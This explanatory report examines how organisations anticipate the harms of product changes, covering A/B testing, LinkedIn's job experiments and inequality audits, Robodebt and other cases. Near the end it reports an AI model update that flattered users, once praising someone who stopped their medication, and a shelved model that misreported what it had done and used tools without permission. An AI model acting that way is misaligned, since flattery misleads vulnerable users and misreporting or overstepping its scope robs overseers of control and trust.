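If 100 out of 1,000 ideas work, tests with 80% power detect 80 of those 100, and about 22 of the other 900 also appear to succeed. Roughly 22% of the apparent successes are therefore false. If power falls to 20%, as it easily can when a test has too few users, more than half of the apparent successes are false.

### What practitioners guess

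People who have run many tests seem to learn how small most effects are. A marketing study had reported that rounding the corners of buttons and other page elements raised clicks by 55%, based on 919 visits. In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) polled 87 people who had each been involved in more than ten A/B tests, and the median prediction was a 0.1% increase. Three new tests, with roughly two to three million users each, then measured increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant. The respondents had volunteered for the poll, and the researchers used it only to decide how small an effect their tests should be able to detect. The poll covers one cosmetic change of a familiar type, so it is weak evidence about forecasting in general.

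The largest set of guesses comes from GuessTheTest, a website that publishes A/B tests and asks visitors which version won. GoodUI analysed 70,149 guesses and found that about 59% were right, against 50% expected by chance. Accuracy on individual tests ranged from about 13% to 94%. The set is much less useful than you might expect from its size, because most of the tests compared wording or visual design, and some of their lessons were already widely known. If new versions won more often than old ones in the published tests, people could also beat 50% by always choosing the new one.

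Some of the answers may also be wrong, so some guesses scored as incorrect may have been correct. GuessTheTest reported a 337% improvement in one test, based on 12 conversions among 75 visitors compared with 3 among 82. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer criticised this result and calculated that it was more likely than not to be false, even on generous assumptions.

### Predicting an average and foreseeing a harm

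A forecaster at the job site could have correctly predicted that the new rule would have no effect on the overall application rate and still have missed 9,000 lost applicants. The forecasters in these studies answered questions that researchers had already written, whereas a team looking for harms has to think of the questions itself. Accuracy in answering set questions is not good evidence of the ability to think of them. Companies such as LinkedIn have relied on experiments to find unintended effects of their changes.

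Some of the findings probably transfer anyway. Overestimated benefits are a problem whoever bears the harm. Asking several people to list possible harms should also help, because each person can add something the others missed, whereas asking several people to forecast a number helps because their errors partly cancel out. Both methods are weaker when people share a blind spot. If five engineers all think of the problem as unwanted messages, their five lists may contain no more about missing messages than one would. Someone who has relied on job alerts while unemployed might add more than a sixth engineer, though none of these studies tested that.

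### The premortem

Several techniques are meant to help teams think of harms, but *Anticipating Unintended Consequences of Technology Using Insights from Creativity Support Tools* (Pang and Reinecke, 2023) reports that none of the 20 researchers interviewed for an earlier study routinely used them.

In a premortem, team members imagine that their project has already failed, and each person writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in a 2007 article in *Harvard Business Review*. He wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes, citing a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. But that experiment looked at the number and kind of reasons people gave and did not check whether they were correct, so it supports the much weaker claim that people produce more explanations.

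The results of a premortem also depend on what the team counts as failure. If the job site's engineers imagine that replies to alerts have fallen, they will look for causes of that fall. They would do better to imagine a newspaper story about people who missed out on jobs because of the new rule, and to ask who those people were. Researchers could test this by giving teams old changes whose real harms only the researchers know, then having some teams hold a premortem and others an ordinary discussion.

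### Farsight

In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct experiment on naming the harms of AI products. Farsight is a tool for people who build applications by writing instructions for a large language model. It shows them news reports about related AI incidents and uses a language model to suggest how people might use the application, whom it might affect and how it could harm them. In an early design study with ten Google employees, none of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered harms when writing such instructions.

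The main study had 42 participants from Google, half of them software engineers. Each spent up to ten minutes alone listing possible harms from an AI feature that summarised emails. They then spent up to 25 minutes on a feature that detected toxic text, with one of three aids: Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, or a written guide that combined a Microsoft exercise with a general list of types of harm. Fourteen people used each aid. Finally, all participants worked alone again, on a feature that summarised articles.

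People named 2.42 more harms on their own after using Farsight than before, and 3.00 more after using Farsight Lite. Those who had used the written guide named 0.14 fewer. This gives some support to Boyarskaya and her co-authors, who argued that general checklists do little to stimulate the imagination. The support is limited because Farsight also gave people ready-made examples and the guide did not. The final task also came in the same session as the first and closely resembled it, so the gain might not last or carry over to a very different product.

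Whether the additional harms were worth naming is less clear. Seven raters, four of whom co-wrote the paper, scored the harms for likelihood and severity without knowing which aid each participant had used. The average scores did not change significantly. On a favourable reading, people named more harms of the same quality, and so more serious ones in total. But the raters barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. With ratings this noisy, the study could easily have missed a change in quality in either direction. It also did not compare the lists with harms that real users had suffered.

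More encouragingly, participants changed how they approached the task. At first, most looked for technical failures, such as an inaccurate summary. Looking for these would reveal nothing wrong with the job site's new rule. Afterwards, more participants began with who would use the feature and for what, and those who had used the full version of Farsight were especially likely to consider people affected indirectly.

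Participants still had to decide which suggestions to take seriously. Wang and colleagues report that, for a maths-tutoring app, the tools suggested that students who did not use it might feel left behind. Some participants considered this kind of harm important, but others argued that the absence of an AI feature should not count as a harm. A team that took the second view would cross the job site's losing group off its list, even if a tool had suggested it.

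## Platform experiments that changed access to jobs

Since people are poor at predicting what a change will do, online companies test changes on real users, and some of these tests affect more than what users click on. Between 2015 and 2019 LinkedIn, the professional networking site that Microsoft owns, varied the contacts it suggested to more than 20 million people. Researchers later found that the suggestions influenced who moved to which job. LinkedIn has also built a system to check whether product changes widen gaps between users. Most of the evidence on the experiments and the system comes from people who worked for the company.

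### What LinkedIn varied

LinkedIn's "People You May Know" feature suggests other members to connect with. Its algorithm estimates how likely a user is to invite someone, how likely that person is to accept, and how much the two will interact afterwards. LinkedIn built several versions that weighted these estimates differently or used new data, and randomly assigned users to them. Because the number of mutual connections was one of the most important inputs, some versions suggested more people who shared many connections with the user (strong ties), and others suggested more people who shared few (weak ties).

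The first wave of tests, in 2015, involved over 4 million users, nearly all of them in the US. The second, in 2019, involved over 16 million around the world. During the study, users made about 2 billion new connections and started 600,000 new jobs. Many of these people would presumably have found work anyway, so the last figure is not a count of jobs the experiments created. The researchers wanted to know whether the type of contact made a difference.

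The tests changed only which contacts LinkedIn suggested. They did not hide vacancies, alter LinkedIn's job recommendations or the order of its job search results, or stop anyone from applying for a job. Users could also ignore the suggestions. This is much milder than ending some people's job alerts. Still, users could not know which suggestions they would have seen in another version.

### Weaker ties and new jobs

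In 1973 the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that acquaintances are especially useful for finding work, because close friends tend to hear about the same openings as you. The idea is hard to test, since people with many acquaintances may also be better at looking for jobs. Five researchers, three of whom worked or had worked at LinkedIn, used the random assignment to avoid this problem and published their results in *Science* in 2022.

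They counted a new tie as leading to a job if, at least a year after the two connected, the user joined a company where the contact already worked. This measure is rough, because the contact may have had nothing to do with the move.

When the researchers used only the differences that came from random assignment, they found that moderately weak ties led to the most jobs. MIT News' *The power of weak ties in gaining new employment* puts the peak at around ten mutual connections. People who received more suggestions for moderately weak ties were twice as likely to get jobs at their new contacts' companies as people who received more strong-tie suggestions, according to a New York Times report reprinted in the NZ Herald. Simple correlations had suggested the reverse, that strong ties led to more jobs, but two accountants with 40 mutual connections might well end up at the same firm whether or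 not LinkedIn introduces them.

When the researchers measured the strength of a tie by how often people messaged each other, the weakest ties helped most. Weak ties helped more in digital industries, while strong ties helped more in industries that relied less on software. The industry results cover only job applications, because the 2019 tests were too recent for the researchers to follow job moves.

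A product team that trusted the correlations would have suggested more close contacts and probably made users slightly less likely to find a new job. The effect on each user would have been small because well under 1% of new ties of any kind led to a job. But if the chance were 0.4% for a moderately weak tie and 0.2% for a strong one, and a million users each gained one new contact, the weak-tie version would lead to 4,000 job moves and the strong-tie version to 2,000. Some of the extra 2,000 jobs would otherwise have gone to someone else. A case reviewer who checked suggested contacts one at a time would see nothing wrong with either version.

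### Consent and unequal chances

The study drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Michael Zimmer, who directs a centre for data ethics at Marquette University, told the New York Times that some users seemed to have had better access to job opportunities than others. He thought anyone running such experiments should consider these long-term consequences. Catherine Flick of De Montfort University called the study more of a corporate marketing exercise, because it implied that people who want more jobs should spend more time on LinkedIn.

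The other issue was consent. LinkedIn's privacy policy said it might use members' data for research, and its policy for outside researchers barred them from experimenting on members. According to the NZ Herald, neither document explicitly said that LinkedIn itself might experiment on members. The company replied that it had acted consistently with its user agreement and had answered research questions "without any experimentation on members". That is hard to reconcile with the study, which describes over 4 million people as "experimental subjects".

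Accounts also differ on whether this was a research project from the start. The New York Times reported that LinkedIn ran the tests to improve its suggestions, and that researchers thought of using them to test Granovetter's theory only after the first wave. MIT News reported that the researchers developed the idea first, and that one of them, Guillaume Saint-Jacques, then joined LinkedIn and had the chance to engineer the experiment. The order matters because people generally expect researchers to ask for their consent, but don't expect this of a company adjusting its product. MIT's ethics board approved the study.

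Karthik Rajkumar, a LinkedIn scientist and co-author, said that no one had been put at a disadvantage in finding a job. But if weaker ties lead to more jobs, people whose version suggested fewer weaker ties had a somewhat worse chance of finding a job than people in other versions. At least one version in 2019 also led users to make fewer new connections overall. In Rajkumar's defence, LinkedIn could not have known in advance which version was best, and the differences per person were small. When the researchers added up all of each person's new ties, they had too little data to confirm that weak, medium and strong ties had different effects.

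The study's lead author, Sinan Aral of MIT, offered a better defence, which was that LinkedIn experiments on some people to give everyone a better algorithm afterwards. This defence holds only if LinkedIn uses what it learns. The company said it had applied the findings to several features, including one that tells members when a connection is hiring. By the time of the 2022 report, however, it had made no changes to People You May Know because of the study. LinkedIn also did not directly answer a question about how it had considered the long-term effects on users' employment. It may have had good reasons for both, but the people who got the worse versions were put at a disadvantage, and the benefit meant to justify this had only partly arrived.

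### Why people object to tests

Releasing a single version of People You May Know to everyone would also have affected people's job prospects without their consent, but probably nobody would have complained. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer (2015) calls this inconsistency the "A/B illusion". She argues that running an A/B test without consent is sometimes more ethical than imposing version A on everyone based on intuition. If nobody knows which version is better, people in the test are no worse off on average than if a manager had guessed.

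In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) looked for the illusion in 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some participants read that he had the checklist printed on the back of doctors' ID badges, some that he put it on posters, and some that he randomly assigned patients to the badge or the poster to find out which worked better. Participants rated his decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The average rating was 3.93 for the badge and 4.35 for the poster, but only 2.74 for the test.

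Meyer and colleagues found this pattern in eight of the nine areas they tried, all except basic income, and healthcare professionals reacted the same way as the public. In the four studies where they classified people's comments, 18% of those who read about a test complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy made that complaint, although nobody had asked for consent in that scenario either.

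In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) offered a simpler explanation, that people may object to a test because they object to one of the options in it. Suppose a test compares a dessert containing dairy with one containing peanuts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% will object to the test even if none of them minds experiments. The numbers fit this explanation well in some scenarios. For example, 19.4% of people objected to each of two retirement-plan policies, and 36.8% objected to testing them against each other, slightly less than the combined 38.8%. Dietvorst and colleagues also reanalysed seven of the scenarios and estimated that people rated the test about the same as whichever policy they liked less. This is an estimate because each participant had rated only one option.

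Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, asked 1,955 people to each rate two policies and a test comparing them. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the test lower than the policy they liked less. About 24% objected to the test without objecting to either policy, so dislike of a policy cannot explain all of the opposition to the test. Still, 37% ranked the test as the best of the three options, compared with 44% who ranked it as the worst.

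Researchers still disagree about how general experiment aversion is. In 2023 Nina Mazar and two co-authors reproduced the original result but found no consistent effect in six modified versions, and concluded that it does not generalise. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the modified versions changed so many things at once that nobody could tell which change mattered.

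Even if the A/B illusion is real, it answers only some of the criticisms of LinkedIn. It is a good reply to the complaint that a random half of users got a worse version, provided that LinkedIn had no reason to expect this beforehand. It doesn't excuse vague privacy policies or a failure to use the results. Meyer and colleagues accept that it is often reasonable to insist on consent before anyone imposes an untested policy. They also warn that organisations that expect objections may stop testing or test in secret. A company that stopped testing would not know whom its changes hurt, and one that tested in secret would keep that information from everyone else.

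### The Atkinson index

In March 2020 Fortune (2020) reported that LinkedIn had begun to check every change to its service for effects on equality. The check uses the Atkinson index, which economists developed to measure income inequality. LinkedIn applies it to measures such as visits to the site ("sessions") and job applications. For *n* users, where user *i* has *xᵢ* sessions, the index is:

A = 1 − [(1/*n*) Σ *xᵢ*^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)) / [(1/*n*) Σ *xᵢ*]

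The bottom of the fraction is the ordinary mean, and the top is an average that gives more weight to users with few sessions. ε (which cannot be 1 in this formula) sets how much more weight they get, and so expresses how much the decision-maker dislikes inequality. If everyone has the same number of sessions, the two averages are equal and the index is 0.

When ε is 0.5, the top of the fraction is simply the mean of the square roots, squared. Here are four invented cases with ten users each:

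| Sessions per user | Mean | Weighted average | Atkinson index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten users at 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Five at 3.5, five at 0.5 | 2 | 1.66 | 0.17 |
| Five at 7, five at 1 | 4 | 3.32 | 0.17 |
| Five at 4, five at 2.5 | 3.25 | 3.21 | 0.01 |

The first two cases have the same mean but different scores. In the second case, the square roots of 3.5 and 0.5 are about 1.87 and 0.71. Their mean is 1.29, which squared is 1.66, so the score is 1 − 1.66/2, or about 0.17. A decision-maker with this ε would accept 17% fewer sessions in total if everyone could have the same number.

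Managers rarely know their own ε, so Saint-Jacques and colleagues suggest finding it with a thought experiment. A manager imagines running a company with a million sessions a week, 95% of them from half of the users. Engineers can reduce that half's share to 70%, but the total number of sessions will fall. The manager then names the lowest total they would accept. By the paper's formula, someone who answers about 749,000 has an ε of 0.5. Using an ε of 0.9 would raise the score of the second case in the table from 0.17 to 0.31.

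The index is useful because nobody needs to decide in advance which groups to compare. If a change widens the gap between people with fast and slow phones, the index can rise even if no one at the company has thought to compare those groups.

However, the index does not measure harm. From the first case in the table to the fourth, every user gains, yet the index rises. From the third to the second, every user loses half of their sessions, and the index stays the same. The index also does not reflect who is at the top and who is at the bottom, so it would not change if the two halves of the second case swapped places. For the same reason, it would not show the loss in the job-alert example. A company therefore needs to look at the index alongside the averages and the results for particular groups.

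### What LinkedIn learned from thousands of experiments

Saint-Jacques and colleagues applied the index to every experiment LinkedIn ran over about a year. They report that changes with a neutral effect on average were often not neutral for everyone. Teams often aim for neutrality, for example when they rebuild part of the site's back end, or promote one feature while checking that this doesn't harm the others.

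Some of LinkedIn's changes reduced inequality. New members who had previously received no notifications got one or two in their first week, which encouraged those most likely to drop out to come back. Improvements to a version of the app for slow connections mainly helped the least active members. LinkedIn also bundled notifications for highly active members, so that someone whose post got 55 reactions would not get 55 messages. This reduced inequality too, but because it mainly affected the most active members, it may not have helped the least active.

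Sessions are also only a proxy for LinkedIn's stated goal of economic opportunity. A member who finds a job and stops visiting the site counts as a loss on this measure. Job applications are a closer measure of that goal. LinkedIn tested Instant Job Notifications, which told active job seekers about suitable vacancies within minutes of their appearing. The feature reduced inequality in applications between users, and vacancies that had attracted few applicants began to attract more. The researchers suggest that poorly connected members benefited most because they were less likely to hear about vacancies through other people.

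The published table for this test lists engagement increases of 6.72% for poorly connected members and 2.66% for well-connected ones. These figures don't show the size of the effects, because the company multiplied the results by a random number to keep them confidential. It drew the number from a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which often gives values close to zero and occasionally values above 3. A published 6.72% could therefore stand for a real effect of 2% or of 50%. The random number is never negative, so the table still shows the direction of each effect.

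Saint-Jacques and colleagues also found that the owners of experiments often had not intended the effect on inequality, whether good or bad. The researchers suggest that designers think of an average user who doesn't exist. This fits the theories of foresight well, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers talked to owners only about the experiments with the largest effects, so they learned little about intentions in a typical experiment. Owners who have just heard that their feature widened a gap also have a reason to say they didn't intend it. The paper gives no counts, so we can't tell what share of the effects were reported as unintended.

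### The monthly review

LinkedIn's process for acting on these results is a form of change review. Every month, analysts calculate how all recent experiments affected inequality and pick out the largest increases and decreases. A core team asks the experiments' owners what each change was for. At a monthly meeting, the team shows the owners the result, asks whether they intended it and agrees on next steps. The team records the case so that later teams can learn which kinds of change tend to widen or narrow gaps.

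If the change reduced inequality, its owners are usually pleased and often invest more in the idea, as they did with Instant Job Notifications. If it increased inequality, the team typically recommends looking more closely at who is losing, for example by comparing countries, or well-connected members with poorly connected ones.

This process has several advantages over asking a team to predict harms. The reviewers start with a measured effect and question the people who know most about the change. They discuss both good and bad results, which probably makes owners more willing to attend. The main weakness is that the owners decide whether to follow the team's recommendations. Saint-Jacques and colleagues do not describe the team having any power to stop a release, and an owner whose feature has raised the company's main metric has little incentive to delay it. A monthly schedule is also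 slow for a company that runs hundreds of tests a day, unless releases wait for the meeting.

### Alerts about particular groups

LinkedIn later added a method that does look at who gains and loses. Friedberg and colleagues measure how far groups are from having equal averages. With two groups, such as men and women, let *s* be one group's average divided by the sum of both averages. Their statistic is then:

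D = 4(*s* − 0.5)²

D is 0 when the averages are equal and 1 when one group has all the views. Suppose men view six jobs a day on average and women view four. Then *s* for women is 0.4 and D is 0.04. If a change raises the men's average to 7.1 and the women's to 4.9, D falls to about 0.034 because the women's average rose by a larger percentage, even though men gained more views. D would also fall if men viewed fewer jobs and women viewed the same number as before, so a fall in D does not necessarily mean that women are better off.

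With so many experiments, chance alone would set off many false alarms. To avoid this, Friedberg and colleagues divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.005% for 1,000 comparisons. In simulations of 1,000 experiments at a time, their method raised no false alarms and detected about 74% of the real differences between groups. They chose a strict threshold partly because experiment owners would stop trusting a system that kept raising false alarms. That choice makes sense for a system that has to win people over, but a strict threshold also misses more real differences. Reviewers who care more about missing a harm than about annoying engineers would choose a looser threshold.

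The method's main real-world example is a group of over 100 LinkedIn experiments in 2021, all meant to give members more value, which the company measured by sessions. LinkedIn kept 2% of members out of all the changes and compared them with everyone else. In October and November, views of jobs and pages rose overall, but the system sent an alert that the gap between men and women had widened.

An automated search through 15 characteristics of members, such as country and number of connections, then narrowed down the problem. Active men and women had responded similarly. Among members who had stopped using the site, the changes brought men back, but women visited even less than before. Probably nobody would have thought to check that group of women separately. Withholding 100 changes from 2% of members also let LinkedIn measure the combined effect of changes that might each have looked harmless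 in their own reviews.

By January 2022 the gap had shrunk and was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero. Friedberg and colleagues think further changes to the site probably helped, but they did not test which ones and do not describe any change LinkedIn made in response to the alert. They also caution that the pattern does not by itself show that the product was unfair, because it could come from differences in behaviour or in society. The alerts covered only men and women because LinkedIn lacked data on other gender identities.

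### Whether LinkedIn fixed the problems it found

Saint-Jacques and colleagues mention one feature that increased inequality and that LinkedIn eventually cancelled, but they don't say that inequality was the reason. Neither they nor Friedberg and colleagues report how many harmful changes the company flagged, altered, withdrew or released anyway, so outsiders can't tell whether it usually fixed the harms it flagged. Both papers were written by people who helped build the systems they describe, and a company has little reason to publish cases in which it found a harm and accepted it.

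The company has continued to publish on fairness. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, Quiñonero-Candela, Wu and colleagues (2023) write that LinkedIn could not pursue its aim of economic opportunity for every worker without using AI at scale. Separately from the weak-ties study, LinkedIn announced that internal audits had led it to change People You May Know, the feature tested in that study, to help members with fewer connections, according to VentureBeat's *LinkedIn says it reduced bias in its connection suggestion algorithm*. The claim that this change "levels the playing field" is LinkedIn's own.

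LinkedIn could settle much of this without revealing commercial secrets. It could publish how many changes its reviewers flagged in a year, what the owners did about each one, and whether the gap had closed when the company tested the revised version. An outside auditor could check a random sample of changes, including some that the system had not flagged.

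## Design decisions reconstructed from case reports

Outsiders can't tell what LinkedIn did about most of the harms its reviewers flagged. Other organisations have had to disclose more, usually under pressure from users, researchers, a court or a public inquiry. In four such cases a change went ahead and did harm, and in two others a company stopped a release. For each case, it helps to ask what people decided, who reviewed the decision, what warning they had, why the warning did not stop the change, how the harm came to light and what followed.

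### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version agreed with users far too readily, which AI researchers call sycophancy. It validated users' doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of what went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies with several reward signals and adjusting the models to make high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, the engineers combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

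Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. The total depends on how much weight each signal gets:

| Weight on user feedback | Honest reply | Flattering reply | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 | Honest |
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 | Honest |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 | Flattering |

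If two changes each move 20% of the weight to user feedback, each looks harmless on its own, and only the two together push the model towards flattery.

OpenAI did test the combined model, so testing the parts separately was not the whole problem. Staff ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. Experts also talked to the model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks", and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test. The automated tests looked good and the users liked the new version. But the A/B test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are close to what the model had been trained to improve through the new reward signal. A team that trains and tests a model with nearly the same proxy is unlikely to discover where the proxy is wrong.

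Some of the experts said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage it. OpenAI also had no pre-release test for it, so the people deciding on the release had only a vague impression to weigh against favourable numbers. They went with the numbers, which OpenAI now calls the wrong decision.

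The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the replies users had reported. In one, ChatGPT said it was proud of someone who had stopped taking their medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. The brief also describes more serious cases, including a man's death, but it links these to sycophancy in ChatGPT generally, not to the few days of this update.

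OpenAI then promised to change its process:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

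The first of these directly addresses what went wrong. But three months later, as Georgetown Law noted, OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for anyone independent to verify them. It was also unclear who had authorised the release. OpenAI implied that the decision-makers knew about the testers' doubts, but did not say what would have changed their minds.

### Cost as a stand-in for medical need

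Unlike ChatGPT's users, who could see the flattery for themselves, patients ranked by a US care-management algorithm had no similar way to notice a problem. Hospitals and insurers use such algorithms to choose people with complex needs for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The developer of one widely used product chose to have it predict each patient's medical costs in the following year.

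*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that did not use race as an input but still gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients, because it used cost as a proxy for need. Cost is a tempting proxy because sick people generally cost more and insurers already have the bills. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care.

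The researchers studied about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their score was in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until those at the margin were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

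Choosing a better proxy alone would have achieved less than that. When the researchers trained new algorithms on the hospital's data, predicting the number of active chronic conditions instead of total cost still nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top 3%, from 14.1% to 26.7%.

Obermeyer and his co-authors worked from outside the company, so we can't learn from their paper who approved the use of cost as the target or whether anyone objected. A conventional accuracy check would probably not have revealed the bias, because the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The hospital also had a form of case review. Doctors were prompted to consider whether each patient with a score above the 55th percentile would benefit from the programme. Their decisions corrected only a small part of the bias, far less than a different target would have. Like the job site's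 case reviewer, each doctor saw individual cases but not the pattern across them.

The researchers found the problem because they could compare the scores with patients' actual health. The developer reproduced the result in data on 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted both health and cost. In that data, Black patients had been sicker than white patients with the same score, and the new version reduced this gap by 84%. This was a test on past records, so it does not show how many more Black patients later received help.

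### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, used no machine learning. Its central design decision was to average people's income. Australians on benefits reported their income every fortnight, and their payments depended on what they had earned in that fortnight, but the tax office supplied figures for longer periods, usually a year. Before 2015, when the two did not match, officials generally investigated, for example by asking the employer for pay records. From 2015 the government began to replace most of this work by asking recipients to explain the difference. If they did not or could not, the system spread their income evenly across the fortnights, dividing a full year's income by 26.

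In an invented example with a simplified benefit rule, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights and owes A$5,850, when she actually owes nothing. Averaging is accurate for people with steady earnings all year, but people often claim benefits because their earnings have not been steady.

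This case has the best evidence of the six, because Australia set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel witnesses and documents. Its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) traces the warnings to 2014, before the scheme began, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that the law did not allow the government to calculate debts this way. In early 2015 officials told the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan might need new legislation. The proposal that later went to cabinet stated that no new legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. The Commission found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask what had changed. Morrison, who later became prime minister, rejects the findings against him.

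Warnings continued once the scheme was running. Recipients and welfare organisations complained loudly from late 2016. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Case review worked here, since a legally trained person examined a single decision and found the fault in the whole design. But the government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so each ruling helped only the person who had brought the case and the system did not change. In 2018 a law firm also gave the government draft advice that averaging was unlawful, but officials never asked for a final version.

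The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it conceded a case in the Federal Court. By then, according to the judge in a later class action, it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government repaid the money and settled the class action for a further A$112 million. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It had heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

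### Meta's AI companions

In early 2024, Meta released chatbots designed for companionship. It had to decide, among other things, whether users under 18 could have romantic or sexual conversations with the chatbots, and whether adults could create romantic characters who were under 18. Much of the public information about these decisions comes from documents that one side selected in a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez.

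Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes internal messages that became public in January 2026. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic characters who were minors. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions. In March 2024 an employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for parental controls to turn the chatbots off, and that the AI group's leaders had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg. The state alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations.

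Meta denies this. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He said that even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg directing that younger users should not have access to explicit chatbots and that adults should not be able to create underage characters for romance. In a message from February 2024 that supports Stone's account, an employee reports that Zuckerberg wanted to block adults from romance with underage characters, and to block explicit conversations for "at least younger teens". If so, Zuckerberg agreed with Sinha's objection. But according to a summary of a meeting the same month, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed". The state's filing contains no messages written by Zuckerberg, so all of this evidence is second-hand. The documents seem to support the allegation that he overruled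 staff more strongly for parental controls than for underage characters.

Whatever Zuckerberg decided, the finished product did not follow the restrictions that Stone described. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found overtly sexualised underage characters on Meta's platforms, and chatbots that took part in sexual role-play with users of any age. In August Reuters revealed Meta guidelines that allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said this part was a mistake and that it was changing its policies. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to AI companions while it built a new version. If Stone is right about Zuckerberg's instructions, Meta failed to make sure the product followed them.

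The lawsuit covered much more than chatbots, and neither the jury nor the judge had to decide whether Zuckerberg had overruled his staff about them. In March 2026 the jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting how safe Facebook and Instagram were for young users. In August the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, found that the company had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay a further $567 million (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*). He also ordered Meta to prevent children in the state from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. He wrote that the platforms' "purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", even where this harms teenagers (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million*). But he declined to order changes to the recommendation algorithms because he thought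 such changes could conflict with free-speech protections and federal law. Meta said it would appeal.

### Two releases that companies stopped

Meta has also withheld a chatbot because of its own red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reported in February that the chatbot had failed these tests. The results emerged through the New Mexico trial, where the computer scientist Damon McCoy told the court that Meta had released other chatbot features without proper testing, according to Hughes (2026), in *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial*. Red-teaming evidently can stop a product at Meta, but one withheld chatbot is little evidence of how often it does.

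More is known about OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* summarised the story, and Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* carried the Wall Street Journal's full report. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also worse at staying within its "scope authorization", meaning it pressed on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

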